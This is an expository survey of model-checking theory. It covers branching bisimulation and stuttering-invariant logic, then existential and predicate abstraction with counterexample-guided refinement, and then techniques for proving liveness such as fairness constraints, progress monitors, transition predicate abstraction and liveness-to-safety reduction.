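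Van Glabbeek and Weijland, who put labels on steps instead of states, independently arrived at nearly the same relation. They introduced branching bisimulation in 1989 for systems in which some steps are visible actions and others are invisible. If a branching bisimulation R relates r to s, and r takes an action a to r′, then s may first take invisible steps to some s′ that R also relates to r, and must then take a to a state that R relates to r′. If a is invisible, s may instead stay where it is, provided that R relates r′ to s.

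The requirement on s′ distinguishes branching bisimulation from Milner's older weak bisimulation, which ignores the states passed on the way. Take a vending machine that, once paid, can serve coffee or switch invisibly to a state from which it can serve only tea. A second machine is the same, except that it can also serve tea directly from the first paid state. Weak bisimulation treats the machines as equivalent, because the first can match the direct tea by switching and then serving. Branching bisimulation does not, because the first machine gives up coffee before it serves tea. With labels on the states, the following formula is true of a freshly paid second machine and false of a freshly paid first one:

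E(E(paid U coffee) U tea)

It requires a run on which coffee remains available right up to the moment when the machine serves tea.

De Nicola and Vaandrager showed exactly how branching bisimulation corresponds to CTL* without X. They translate a system with labelled steps into one with labelled states by placing a new state in the middle of every visible step and labelling it with the action. All the original states get the same blank label. For finite systems, two states are branching bisimilar exactly when their translations agree on every CTL* formula without X, if the path quantifiers range over finite paths as well as infinite ones. With the usual quantifiers, the logic corresponds to the version of branching bisimulation that takes divergence into account. The translated system is larger by only a constant factor, so engineers can use tools made for one kind of system on the other.

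Doron Peled and Thomas Wilke proved in *Stutter-invariant temporal properties are expressible without the next-time operator* (1997) that every LTL property that is invariant under stuttering can be expressed without X. For example, F(p ∧ X ¬p), "at some point p is true and then immediately false", contains X but is invariant under stuttering. It is equivalent to F(p ∧ F ¬p), because if p holds and later fails, there must be a step where p holds followed immediately by one where it fails.

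Their translation can make the formula exponentially longer, as *A Note on a Question of Peled and Wilke Regarding Stutter-Invariant LTL* (2000) points out. Deciding whether an LTL formula is invariant under stuttering is PSPACE-complete. Writing formulas without X avoids both problems. It also allows partial-order reduction, in which a model checker explores only some of the possible orders of steps that don't affect each other.

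A formula that contains X can distinguish different numbers of repetitions only up to a limit. Kučera and Strejček (2005), in *The stuttering principle revisited*, extend the principle to formulas with a given nesting depth of X and U. For example, a formula whose X operators are not nested can distinguish one copy of a label from two, but not two copies from three.

### Computing the equivalence

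Partition refinement needs one change to compute stuttering equivalence. The algorithm splits a group B by whether each state can reach a group G along a path that stays inside B until its last step, instead of requiring a direct step into G.

For the three-step increment, the algorithm starts with two groups, the three states with x = 0 and the one state with x = 1. Every state in the first group can reach x = 1 by passing only through states in that group, so the algorithm stops there, and merging each group gives back the one-step system. Ordinary refinement would separate all four states. The four-state machine with idle, busy-a, busy-b and off doesn't shrink under the new method either, because busy-a can reach idle and busy-b can't.

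With n states and m steps as before, the running times have fallen as follows:

- The first polynomial algorithm, by Browne and colleagues in 1988, took O(n⁵) time, according to De Nicola and Vaandrager.
- Groote and Vaandrager reduced this to O(m·n) in 1990.
- In 2016, Groote and Wijs, in *An O(m log n) Algorithm for Stuttering Equivalence and Branching Bisimulation*, announced O(m log n), the same as for ordinary bisimulation. *Stuttering equivalence is too slow!* (2016) gave two counterexamples on which the algorithm takes longer, with time growing in proportion to m times the largest number of steps leaving any state. It also supplied corrections that achieve O(m log n).
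- *A simpler O(m log n) algorithm for branching bisimilarity* (2019) achieved the same bound directly on systems with labelled steps.

For a million states, n is about 50,000 times as large as log n. The most recent advance uses many processors at once to bring the time down to linear (*Linear parallel algorithms to compute strong and branching bisimilarity*, cited in *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking*, 2025).

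Engineers often run such an algorithm first, even when they want to check a relation that takes more computation, such as inclusion of runs, because merging equivalent states can make the system much smaller.

### Deadlines counted in steps

A requirement such as "a grant follows every request within three steps" is not invariant under stuttering, so no formula without X can express it. Merging invisible steps does not change the truth of AG(request → AF grant), but this formula sets no deadline. An abstract model may always grant a request within three steps while the implementation needs three hundred machine instructions for the same work, and we cannot infer the time in milliseconds from the number of steps in the model.

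Abadi and Lamport, in *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, handle deadlines with the ordinary methods for concurrent systems. If the current time is a variable of the system, the passing of time is a visible change. "Before the grant, the clock never goes more than three milliseconds past the time of the request" is then a safety property that can be written without X, and extra steps that take no time cannot affect it.

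When time is a variable in the model, a modelling error can make the clock stop, or advance by ever smaller amounts and never pass some limit. If the clock stops two milliseconds after a request, the deadline never passes, and the model satisfies the requirement without ever granting anything. The engineer must therefore also show that time eventually passes every bound, which is a liveness property. An equivalence that treats time as visible also reduces the model less, because it can no longer merge states with different clock readings.

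## Over-approximating abstraction and universal properties, 1989 to 2003

Partition refinement finds the smallest equivalent model, but its input is the system itself, which may be too large to build. From 1989, researchers instead chose the abstract states first and then constructed a model guaranteed to simulate the system.

In Robert Kurshan's 1989 method, as Clarke and colleagues describe it, the user supplied abstract versions of the system and the specification, along with maps (homomorphisms) from the real processes to the abstract ones. Kurshan's tool, COSPAN, checked these maps automatically and then tested whether the specification allowed every run of the model. In 1992 and 1994, Clarke and colleagues published a method that derived the model from the program text, so no map needed checking. They also determined for which temporal formulas the method is sound. Their derivation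 resembles abstract interpretation, a theory Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, in which one executes a program on descriptions of values, such as "even", rather than on the values themselves.

### Existential abstraction

Existential abstraction, which gave the three-state model of the machine, starts in general from a map h that sends every concrete state to an abstract state. Each abstract state stands for the concrete states that h sends to it, and there is at least one. The rest of the model follows from h:

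- An abstract state is initial if at least one of its concrete states is initial.
- The model has a step from a to b if at least one concrete state of a can step to at least one concrete state of b.
- An abstract state has the same labels as its concrete states.

The last rule makes sense only if any two states that h merges agree on every basic fact the property mentions. Merging busy-a with busy-b meets this condition, but merging idle with busy-a does not. If that merged state got both labels, "busy" would be true at the start of the model although the machine starts in idle.

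Clarke and colleagues meet the condition by allowing only abstract values in properties. If h keeps only the parity of x, a property can include "x is even" but not "x = 4".

This model has the fewest initial states and steps the construction allows for a given h. Removing any step would leave some concrete step without a match.

### The preservation theorem

The proof uses the lemma that if s₀, s₁, s₂, … is a run of the system, then h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … is a run of the model. This holds because, by definition, the model has a step from h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁) whenever the system has a step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁.

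The theorem is that every ACTL* formula that is true at h(s) is also true at s. To prove it by induction, one proves at the same time that every condition true of the abstract run h(π) is also true of the concrete run π. In ACTL*, "not" appears only before basic facts, which leaves these cases:

- **Basic facts and their negations.** By the labelling condition, s and h(s) agree on them.
- **"And" and "or".** Whichever parts are true at h(s) are true at s by the induction hypothesis.
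- **Aψ.** Suppose Aψ is true at h(s), and take any run π from s. By the lemma, h(π) is a run from h(s), so it satisfies ψ. By the induction hypothesis, π satisfies ψ too. Since π was any run from s, Aψ is true at s.
- **X, U and the other temporal operators.** The n-th state of h(π) is the image of the n-th state of π. If q holds from position n of h(π) and p holds from every earlier position, the same is true of π, so p U q carries over. The other operators work in the same way.

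Every initial state of the system maps to an initial state of the model, so an ACTL* formula that is true of the model is true of the system. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues give a shorter proof in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003). The pairs (s, h(s)) form a simulation, and simulation preserves ACTL*. The longer proof makes it easier to see why it has no similar case for E. If Eψ is true at h(s), some abstract run from h(s) satisfies ψ, but that run need not be the image of any concrete run.

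The theorem also covers liveness properties if the system never deadlocks, but deadlock freedom is hard to check on the abstract model. If h merges a deadlocked state with one that has a successor, the merged state has a successor too, so the model doesn't show the deadlock. Clarke and colleagues recommend proving a stronger progress property instead, such as that something useful happens infinitely often on every run. Their programs repeat a final state forever, so a program that has stopped would violate such a property. One of the three adds in a footnote that engineers should want this stronger property anyway, because it is better to know that a system will do useful work than that it might.

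### Staying off, and being able to reach off

The preservation theorem applies to AG(off → AG off), so once the four-state machine is off, it stays off, as its three-state model does. The theorem does not apply to AG EF off, which is true of the model but false of the machine, which can never leave busy-b.

In the model, busy stands for both busy-a and busy-b, and it has a step to off only because busy-a has one. EF off is therefore true at busy but false at busy-b.

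A purely existential property can also fail to carry over. Suppose we delete the machine's step from idle to busy-a. The model stays the same. Its step from idle to busy remains because the machine can still step from idle to busy-b, and under the definition the steps from busy-a still count even though busy-a is now unreachable. EF off is therefore still true of the model but false of the machine, which can no longer reach off.

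If "off" means a safe shutdown, this error is dangerous. The checker reports that shutdown always remains possible, so it produces no counterexample that an engineer could compare with the machine. Weak preservation allows false alarms for universal properties, but an over-approximation can also make a false existential property pass the check.

### Exact abstraction

Clarke and colleagues also give a condition under which all of CTL* carries over in both directions. They call an abstraction exact if every concrete state of an initial abstract state is initial and, whenever the model has a step from a to b, every concrete state of a can step to every concrete state of b. A sequence of concrete states is then a run exactly when its image is a run, so the induction also works for E and in the reverse direction.

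They guarantee exactness with a congruence condition on the program's basic operations, each written as a relation between values. Replacing any of the values with others that h maps to the same abstract value must never change whether the relation holds. This condition is very strict. Suppose h keeps only parity and a program adds 1 to x at each step. The relation x′ = x + 1 holds when x = 2 and x′ = 3 but not when x = 4 and x′ = 7, although the parities are the same. Even leaving x unchanged violates the condition, since 2 = 2 but 2 ≠ 4.

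In their experience, exact abstractions allow too little simplification to be of much use, and they left out most of the proofs. The condition is stronger than necessary for CTL* alone. It is enough that merged states have the same labels and can step to the same abstract states. The parity model of the counter, which alternates between even and odd, is bisimilar to the counter if the labels record only parity. Busy-a and busy-b fail this weaker condition too.

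Another way to get exact answers is to require them for one property only. Dams, Grumberg and Gerth, in *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL* (1993), start from a single abstract state that stands for the whole system. They split it according to the basic facts in the property, then according to larger and larger parts of the formula, until each part is either true in all the concrete states of an abstract state or false in all of them. The finished model agrees with the system on that property. If the property is true in an unfinished model, it is also true in the system, so a checker can stop early. But each split requires computing which concrete states satisfy part of the formula, which is much of the work of checking the system directly.

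### Building the model from the program text

Even the ordinary existential abstraction can take too much computation to construct. One can write the program as a logical formula that relates old values to new ones, but building the model then requires searching, for each pair of abstract states, for concrete values that satisfy the whole formula. Clarke and colleagues often found this search impossible in practice, so they abstract each basic operation separately and combine the results.

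This shortcut can add steps but never removes any. Suppose a program takes a step only when x < y and y < x + 2, and h keeps only the parity of each integer. The two conditions together force y = x + 1, so one number is even and the other odd. But each condition alone can hold for any combination of parities, so the approximate model also allows the step when both numbers are even. The approximate model simulates the existential abstraction, which simulates the system, so universal properties still carry over to the system. The extra steps only make it more likely that a property true of the system is false in the approximate model.

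Galois connections can give more precise models. Their abstract states may overlap and are ordered by precision. For example, "x ≤ 5" is more precise than "x ≤ 8", which is more precise than "any x". A Galois connection consists of two maps that preserve this order. The map γ takes an abstract state a to the set of concrete states it describes, and α takes a set C of concrete states to its most precise abstract description. The set γ(α(C)) must contain all of C, and α(γ(a)) must be at least as precise as a.

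When abstract states overlap, several may describe the same successor, and the result of a check can depend on which of them the model steps to. In an example of Grumberg's, a system starts in a state s₁, moves at once to s₂ or s₃, and never returns to s₁. The fact q holds in s₂ and s₃. The abstract states describe the sets {s₁}, {s₂, s₃} and {s₁, s₂, s₃}. If the model has a step to every abstract state that contains a successor, it can go from {s₁} to {s₁, s₂, s₃}, where q is not guaranteed, so AX AG q is false in the model. If it steps only to the most precise description, {s₂, s₃}, the formula is true. A model with just the two states {s₁} and {s₂, s₃} would also have proved the formula, so restricting steps to the most precise description matters only when abstract states overlap.

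Dams and colleagues showed in 1997 that, under a few conditions, using the most precise descriptions gives the best possible model for the chosen abstract states. No other model over those states makes more formulas true while ensuring that they also hold in the system. Their model has a second set of steps for existential properties, because a single set could preserve both universal and existential properties only if the model were bisimilar to the system. They cite Loiseaux and others (1995) for this result.

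### The experiments of 1994

Clarke and colleagues first tested the method on a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers by repeated shifting and adding. Abstraction modulo m suits arithmetic because the remainders of two numbers determine the remainders of their sum and product. For each pair of input remainders i and j, the specification required that after every request the circuit eventually signals completion, and at that moment either reports an overflow or outputs a number with remainder i·j modulo m.

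They checked this for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32, a total of 1,300 formulas. No two of these values of m share a factor, and their product is 110,880, more than the 65,536 possible outputs, so by the Chinese remainder theorem the five remainders determine the output. The checks took just under 30 minutes of processor time, while checking the same formulas on the full circuit proved impractical.

The abstraction kept one of the two factors at full precision, because that factor's bits control when the circuit adds and when it stops. The loop's progress therefore stayed visible in the finite model, which made it possible to prove the liveness part of the specification, that the circuit eventually finishes.

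A multiplier that always reported an overflow would satisfy this specification, so they added a second check, using an abstraction that keeps only the number of bits in each value. If the two factors have at most 16 bits between them, the product fits and the circuit must not report an overflow. If they have at least 18 bits, the circuit must report one. With 17 bits, the product may or may not overflow, so the specification left that case open. This check took less than a minute.

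In another experiment, an array of cells sorts eight 16-bit numbers by comparing neighbours. The abstraction records only whether each number is less than a constant c, and the checker treats c as a parameter, so a single check covers every value of c. Clarke and colleagues proved that all numbers less than c eventually reach the correct side of the others and stay there. If this holds for every c, the array ends up sorted. The abstraction loses the order of two numbers on the same side of c, but the property doesn't depend on that order. They used a second formula to prove that the array only rearranges the numbers. The two proofs took just under five minutes, and the full array was too large to check in the available memory.

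The largest example, the pipelined circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states, had 64 registers of 64 bits each. Checking addition required only the two registers that supply the operands and the one that receives the result, so the abstraction merged all other register addresses into "other". It distinguished four possibilities for the contents of a register: the first operand, the second operand, their sum, or anything else. The addresses and operands were again parameters. The check took slightly less than six and a half hours. The largest version of the circuit that earlier methods had handled, with 8 registers of 32 bits, had taken about four and a half hours.

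In all these examples a person who understood the design chose the abstraction. The short running times do not include that work.

### Spurious counterexamples

When a universal property is false of the model, the checker produces an abstract run that violates it. A traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red satisfies AG AF red, meaning that it always turns red again. If h merges green and yellow into "go", the model can stay in "go" for ever, because the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The run red, go, go, … is a spurious counterexample, since the real light cannot do this. (Such loops are the main reason why finite over-approximations lose liveness.)

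Such a loop can also be a genuine counterexample. The run idle, busy, busy, … violates AF off in the three-state model, and the machine can match it by staying in busy-b.

To test a finite abstract run a₁, …, aₙ, the checker starts with the set of all concrete initial states in a₁. It then computes which states of a₂ the system can reach from them in one step, which states of a₃ from those, and so on. If the set becomes empty, the counterexample is spurious. In an example with twelve concrete states, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), merge them in threes into four abstract states and test the run through all four. The successive sets are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {9} and the empty set, so the run fails at the third abstract state, {7, 8, 9}:

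- State 9 is a dead end. The system can reach it along this run but cannot go on from it to the fourth abstract state.
- State 7 is a "bad" state. It has a step to the fourth abstract state, but the system cannot reach it along this run.
- State 8 is irrelevant, being neither reachable along this run nor able to go on.

The spurious run exists because h merged 7 with 9, so separating them removes it.

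Counterexamples to liveness usually end in a loop. One abstract loop may correspond to concrete loops of several lengths, and unwinding it until the whole pattern repeats can take exponentially many rounds. Grumberg explains that far fewer are enough. If the smallest abstract state on the loop stands for m concrete states, a concrete run that goes round m + 1 times must visit one of them twice, and it can repeat the part in between forever. In the traffic light example, "go" stands for two states, green and yellow, so three rounds are enough to check the counterexample. The light can be green and then yellow, but it cannot stay in "go" for a third step, so the counterexample is spurious. Separating yellow from green restores the original model, which satisfies AG AF red.

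### Predicate abstraction and the refinement loop

Kurshan's localization reduction of 1994 already used counterexamples to improve a model. It started with the components closest to the specification and let all other variables take any value. If a counterexample was spurious, it restored more variables. Each variable was either fully present or free, so one refinement could greatly enlarge the model.

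Predicate abstraction, which Graf and Saïdi proposed in 1997, allows finer distinctions. It merges all concrete states that agree on a few chosen conditions on the variables, such as x < y and x = y. With k conditions there are at most 2ᵏ abstract states, even if the variables range over all integers. Clarke and colleagues report that the SLAM and Bandera projects for checking software used variants of predicate abstraction.

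The refinement loop of 2000 takes its first abstraction from the program in a similar way:

1. Collect the conditions that appear in the property and in the program's branches, and merge states that agree on all of them.
2. Check the property on the existential abstraction. If it is true, it is true of the system, and the loop ends.
3. If it is false, test the counterexample on the concrete system. If it is genuine, report it, and the loop ends.
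4. If it is spurious, split the abstract state where it fails so that dead ends and bad states are separate, and return to step 2.

For example, let x and y each range over 0, 1 and 2, and let the conditions be x = y, x < y and y = 2. Three independent conditions would have eight combinations of truth values, but only five can occur here, since x cannot, for instance, both equal y and be less than y. Clarke and colleagues define their map h on groups of related variables, so it takes only these five values. A separate map for each variable could not express a condition like x < y.

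Step 4 usually allows several splits, because irrelevant states can go on either side. Finding the split that adds the fewest abstract states is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. Clarke and colleagues put all irrelevant states with the bad ones. This split eliminates the counterexample and can be computed efficiently, but it does not always produce the smallest model.

The refinement loop always ends on a finite system, because each split makes a finite group of states smaller. It decides every ACTL* property whose violations show up on a single path or cycle. The original algorithm could not handle properties whose violations need more than one run. For example, refuting AX(AX tea ∨ AX coffee) for the open vending machine requires two branches after payment, one that serves tea and one that serves coffee.

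### The Fujitsu processor

Clarke and colleagues tried the loop on seven smaller designs, three of them industrial. They compared it with the model checker NuSMV, to which they had added a standard method for removing variables that cannot affect the property. The loop was faster on all seven, by factors of about 1.2 to 41.

They then used it to check the transfers on the internal buses of a Fujitsu multimedia processor. The processor's description took about 61,500 lines of Verilog, a hardware language. Leaving out three kinds of operational unit reduced the design to about 4,000 registers, and Fujitsu's engineers then removed the data path by hand. This left about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements), or 350 variables in the checker's input language.

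Two leading model checkers failed on this reduced design. The refinement loop abstracted 144 of its variables and, after three refinements, found a previously unknown bug. People had first cut the design by hand from 4,000 registers to 500, and the preservation theorem covers only the automatic abstraction that followed. A property proved for the reduced design is therefore guaranteed to hold for the whole processor only if the manual reduction kept every relevant behaviour.

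Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues soon extended the loop to systems that combine discrete and continuous variables, in *Verification of Hybrid Systems Based on Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. *Counterexample-guided Control* (2003) adapted it to games between a system and its controller, in which a counterexample is a strategy rather than a run. When an abstract state stands for infinitely many concrete states, the termination argument for finite systems no longer applies, and the loop may keep splitting abstract states forever.

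## Why finite over-approximations lose liveness, and how it was recovered, from 1997

The preservation theorem covers liveness, yet Podelski and Rybalchenko (2005), in *Transition Predicate Abstraction and Fair Termination*, call predicate abstraction "inherently limited to safety properties". The two claims are compatible. AF p is universal, so if it holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the concrete system, provided the concrete system never gets stuck. But a finite model often has a loop on which p never holds, even when the system has no such run. AF p is then false in the model, so the theorem can't be used to show that it holds in the system.

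### Systems that stop early

The no-deadlock condition requires every reachable concrete state to have at least one successor. Suppose a concrete system violates it because it has a single state, "working", and no steps, while the model goes from "working" to "done" and stays there. The model simulates the system, because there are no steps to match. AF done is true of the model, but the system never reaches "done".

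Dams and colleagues exclude this case by adding to AF p the condition that a next state exists. The formula is then neither universal nor existential, which is why they remark on the existential character of liveness. They stated their preservation results in the μ-calculus mainly because CTL* notation hides this condition.

An over-approximation can hide a deadlock, because the no-deadlock condition, AG EX true, is a mixed property. One remedy is to treat "some step is possible" as a basic fact on which merged states must agree. AG(some step is possible) is then a universal safety property and carries over to the system. If stopped states are instead treated as repeating forever, the model in the example needs a step from "working" to "working" to match the system, so AF done is false in the model too.

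### The countdown program

Podelski and Rybalchenko illustrate the problem of loops with a program that starts with any natural number y and subtracts 1 while y is positive, so it always terminates. Predicate abstraction with the conditions y > 0 and y = 0 merges all positive values into one state. Because the program can go from 3 to 2, that state has a step to itself, which the model can repeat for ever.

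Splitting the merged state into y = 1 and y > 1 doesn't help, because the step from 3 to 2 stays inside the second part. Splitting the positive numbers into odd and even gives two parts that lead only to each other or to zero, but the two parts form a cycle, so the abstract model can still run forever. This split is an exception to Podelski and Rybalchenko's claim that after any such split at least one part has a step to itself.

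Pnueli (2008) gives the general reason in *Verification of Progress Properties*: the program has arbitrarily long runs that all end, and no finite-state program can behave like that. To prove it, suppose that a model with n states simulates the system, and that some run of the system begins with n + 1 states where p is false. The model matches them with states t₀, …, tₙ, where p is also false. Since the model has only n states, tᵢ = tⱼ for some i < j. It can therefore go from t₀ to tᵢ and then repeat the part from tᵢ to tⱼ forever, which violates AF p. If the system can delay p for arbitrarily many steps, this happens for every n, so no finite refinement removes all such cycles.

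If a single number k limits how many steps any run takes before p, a suitable finite model exists. Each state reachable before p has a count, which is the most steps the system can still take from there until p holds. The model merges states with the same count. It also merges all the p-states into one further state, and the remaining reachable states, which occur only after p, into another. Each step before p lowers the count or reaches p, so the model satisfies AF p. For a system that never gets stuck, a finite over-approximation without extra assumptions can therefore prove AF p exactly when such a k exists. If a model with n states satisfies AF p, then p holds within n − 1 steps in every run of the system.

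By König's lemma, a program with one starting state and finitely many choices at each step always has such a k if AF p holds. But the model may have to be large. A loop that counts down from 1,000 needs a different abstract state for nearly every value, so abstraction hardly reduces the number of states in the loop.

Safety properties don't have this problem. Pnueli shows that if AG p is true of a system, one can prove it using a model with a single boolean variable, which records whether the state satisfies an invariant that implies p. Pnueli calls this proof "straightforward but not very useful", since it requires already knowing the invariant.

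### Fairness constraints and fair simulation

An alternative to removing a false loop is to exclude the runs that stay in it forever. Bustan and Grumberg, in *Applicability of Fair Simulation*, describe this as a common way to deal with the unrealistic infinite runs that abstraction adds. They choose a set F of states and call a run fair if it visits F infinitely often. The quantifiers A and E then range over fair runs only.

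In the traffic light model that merges green and yellow into "go", requiring infinitely many visits to "red" excludes the run that stays in "go" forever. AG AF red then holds in the model, but only because the constraint assumes it. A fairness constraint is sound if every concrete run that matters satisfies it, and the engineer needs an independent reason to believe that. In concurrent programs, the reason is usually that the scheduler gives every process a turn.

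The concrete system's fairness constraints must also become weaker in the model, so that every fair concrete run has a fair image. "J holds infinitely often" becomes "the run infinitely often visits abstract states that contain at least one J-state". Strong fairness requires q to hold infinitely often if p does. In the model, p must be treated as true only in abstract states where every represented state satisfies p, and q must be treated as true in any abstract state where at least one represented state satisfies q.

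Ordinary simulation could match a fair concrete run with an unfair abstract one, which the checker ignores. Bustan and Grumberg compare four definitions of fair simulation that prevent this, from strictest to most permissive. In the game from the earlier sections, the refuter moves in the concrete system and the prover answers in the model.

| Fair simulation | Requirement in addition to matching labels | Time to check |
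|---|---|---|
| Direct | The prover answers every fair state with a fair state at once | O(m·n) |
| Delay | After every fair state of the refuter, the prover reaches one within finitely many rounds | polynomial |
| Game | If the refuter's whole run is fair, so is the prover's | polynomial |
| Exists | Every fair concrete run has a fair abstract run that matches it state by state | PSPACE-complete |

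Under all four definitions, any ACTL* property that holds over the model's fair runs also holds over the system's, and if every state is fair the four relations are identical. Under the exists definition, the prover can in effect see the refuter's entire run before answering, which makes the relation computationally hard to check. Henzinger, Kupferman and Rajamani introduced the game definition in *Fair simulation*, first published in 1997, and showed that it implies inclusion of fair runs. It is less convenient for reducing models, because merging states that fairly simulate each other can add fair runs. In an example from Bustan and Grumberg, every fair run contains infinitely many a's and infinitely many b's, but merging creates a fair run with only a's.

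As with ordinary simulation, the model may include every fair run of the system without fairly simulating it. In *Bridging the Gap Between Fair Simulation and Trace Inclusion*, Kesten, Piterman and Pnueli (2003) wanted to show that three dining philosophers, a standard example of processes competing for shared forks, are an abstraction of four. Testing directly whether the model includes every fair run requires complementing an automaton, which they considered hopeless for their system of about 1,800 states. They proved that fair simulation always succeeds when this inclusion holds, provided the user adds suitable auxiliary variables to the concrete system. For the vending machines, such a variable would record a guess, made at payment, about which drink comes next, and a constraint would discard runs with wrong guesses. The split machine can then match the open one by choosing its paid state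 according to the guess.

### Progress monitors

A scheduler doesn't explain why the countdown ends. Kesten and Pnueli, in *Verification by Augmented Finitary Abstraction*, solved this by deriving a fairness constraint from a ranking function, which gives each state a value that cannot keep decreasing for ever, such as a natural number. Balaban (2007), in *Shape Analysis by Augmentation, Abstraction, and Transformation*, sets out the construction for a ranking function δ:

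1. Add a variable dec to the concrete system. Each step sets it to 1 if δ decreases, to 0 if δ stays the same, and to −1 otherwise.
2. Add the strong fairness constraint that if dec is 1 infinitely often, it is also −1 infinitely often.
3. Abstract the extended system, but leave dec alone, since it has only three values.

The added part is a progress monitor. It excludes no concrete run, because dec can always take the required value and a ranking function that decreases infinitely often must also increase infinitely often.

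For the countdown, let δ be y. The abstract state y > 0 still has a step to itself, as it must by the cycle argument, but this step now sets dec to 1. A run that repeats it forever has infinitely many decreases and no increases, so it is unfair. All fair runs terminate, so the program does too.

The method is sound for every LTL property. Any run of the original system extends to a run of the monitored system that satisfies the new constraint. The image of that run is a fair run of the model, so it has every property the checker has proved for all fair runs. Kesten and Pnueli also proved that the method is complete, meaning that if an LTL property is true of a system, some monitor and some finite abstraction make it provable. *Verification by augmented abstraction* (Kesten, Pnueli and Vardi, 2001) gives a version of the theorem in terms of automata.

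Completeness doesn't tell anyone how to find the monitor. Pnueli constructs it from an existing proof of the property, and termination is undecidable, so no tool can find a monitor for every program that needs one. Still, the method asks less of the user than a proof by hand. Balaban's example has two nested loops:

- x starts as an arbitrary positive integer, and the outer loop runs while x > 0.
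- Each round of the outer loop sets y to an arbitrary positive integer, counts y down to 0, and then subtracts 1 from x.

A conventional termination proof needs one ranking function that decreases at every step. Balaban's is a triple that includes terms such as 4x and 2y and corrections for the current line of the program. With monitors, the user only has to supply x and y separately. A run that stays forever in the inner loop decreases y infinitely often without increasing it. A run that keeps repeating the outer loop decreases x infinitely often without increasing it, although y increases again in each round. Model checking establishes this automatically.

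A failed check can also suggest what to add to the model. A counterexample is a path followed by a loop, and Pnueli distinguishes three results of trying to reproduce it in the concrete system. If the concrete path returns to the same state after the loop, the counterexample is genuine. If the path gets blocked, the model needs another predicate. If the path completes the loop but ends in a different concrete state, it is a spiral, and the model may need another ranking function.

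### Abstracting pairs of states

Podelski and Rybalchenko's own solution is transition predicate abstraction, which groups pairs of states instead of single states. Each pair consists of an earlier and a later state of the same run, any number of steps apart. For the countdown, one group contains the pairs in which y is positive in the first state and at least 1 lower in the second. Another contains the pairs in which the program is in the loop in the first state and has left it by the second.

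The user supplies a finite set of conditions on pairs, such as "the new y is at most the old y minus 1". The algorithm then builds the groups as follows:

1. For each program step, find all the supplied conditions that the step guarantees. Their conjunction describes a group.
2. Extend the pairs in each group by one more program step, and again find the conditions that the result guarantees. If this gives a new group, add it.
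3. Stop when no new group appears. This always happens, because finitely many conditions have finitely many conjunctions.

The program terminates if every group is well-founded, meaning that no infinite sequence of states has each consecutive pair in the group. The graph of groups may contain cycles, and the algorithm doesn't look for them.

The proof uses Ramsey's theorem. Suppose the program has an infinite run s₁, s₂, …. For all i < j, the pair (sᵢ, sⱼ) belongs to at least one of the finitely many groups, so we can assign each pair to one group that contains it. By Ramsey's theorem, there are infinitely many positions k₁ < k₂ < … such that all pairs of states at these positions are assigned to the same group. The states at these positions form an infinite sequence whose consecutive pairs are all in that group, so the group is not well-founded.

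The groups need to cover pairs of states several steps apart. A program that alternates for ever between states a and b has two single steps, (a, b) and (b, a), and a group that contains just one of them is well-founded. But two steps give the pair (a, a), and no group that contains it is well-founded, since a can repeat for ever.

Checking one group means checking that one simple loop terminates. Podelski and Rybalchenko report that their prototype checked more than 500 such loops in a couple of milliseconds. The method also proves termination for some programs where a conventional ranking function is hard to find. One such program repeatedly replaces (x, y) with either (x − 1, x) or (y − 2, x + 1), and no lexicographic combination of x, y and x + y decreases at every step.

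Fairness needs no abstraction here, because the edges between groups record which program steps produced them. In one example, a process increases y for as long as x = 1 and then counts y down, while a second process sets x to 0. If the second process never gets a turn, the program runs forever. The group for the first loop is therefore not well-founded, but all its pairs come from steps the first process takes while the second could have moved. Under weak fairness, no infinite run can consist of such steps alone, so the algorithm can ignore the group.

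### Turning liveness into safety

For finite systems, one can also reduce liveness to safety, which many efficient tools can check. To check that p eventually holds, *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) adds to the system a memory that can store one state and a flag that records whether p has held yet. A run may copy its current state into the memory at most once, at any point. The new safety property is that the flag is set whenever the system returns to the stored state.

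This property is true exactly when AF p is true of the original system. If AF p is false, some infinite run never satisfies p. The system is finite, so that run repeats a state. Storing that state on its first visit violates the safety property when the run returns to it. Conversely, a violation gives a path that returns to an earlier state without p ever having held. The system can repeat the part between the two visits forever, so AF p is false. The search is larger, because the extended version of a system with n states has 2n(n + 1) states, although a run may reach only some of them.

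The reduction fails on infinite systems. A program that starts with x = 0 and adds 1 forever violates AF(x < 0), but it never returns to an earlier state, so the new safety property is true. A checker that relied on the reduction would wrongly conclude that AF(x < 0) holds. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues describe a repair in *Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive* that looks for a repeated abstract state instead of a repeated concrete one. This is sound because the abstraction is finite, but it brings back the false loops, by the cycle argument. Tools therefore combine it with ranking functions.

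### Finding ranking functions

A 2025 algorithm by Cimatti and colleagues finds the predicates and ranking functions automatically. It builds on rlive, which Xia, Cimatti and colleagues presented in *Avoiding the Shoals*. Rlive reduces liveness checking in finite systems to a series of safety checks. Both algorithms prove properties of the form "q eventually holds forever", and tools can reduce any LTL property to this form. As the algorithms search, they collect "shoals", sets of states from which q can fail only finitely many more times, and don't search those states again.

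In the infinite case, the algorithm looks for a path that visits the same abstract state twice, with q false both times, and that no known well-founded relation rules out. If it cannot turn the path into a concrete loop, it refines the abstraction. If the system can go round the loop only up to some fixed number of times, the algorithm adds predicates. If the system can go round any finite number of times but not for ever, a solver tries to construct a ranking function. Either step can fail, in which case the algorithm may run for ever.

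On a wide set of benchmarks, the new algorithm solved more problems than the previous leading method, which combined abstract loop detection with ranking functions. It was also faster on average and did better on both true and false properties. But each method solved problems that the other did not, so running both would solve significantly more than either alone.

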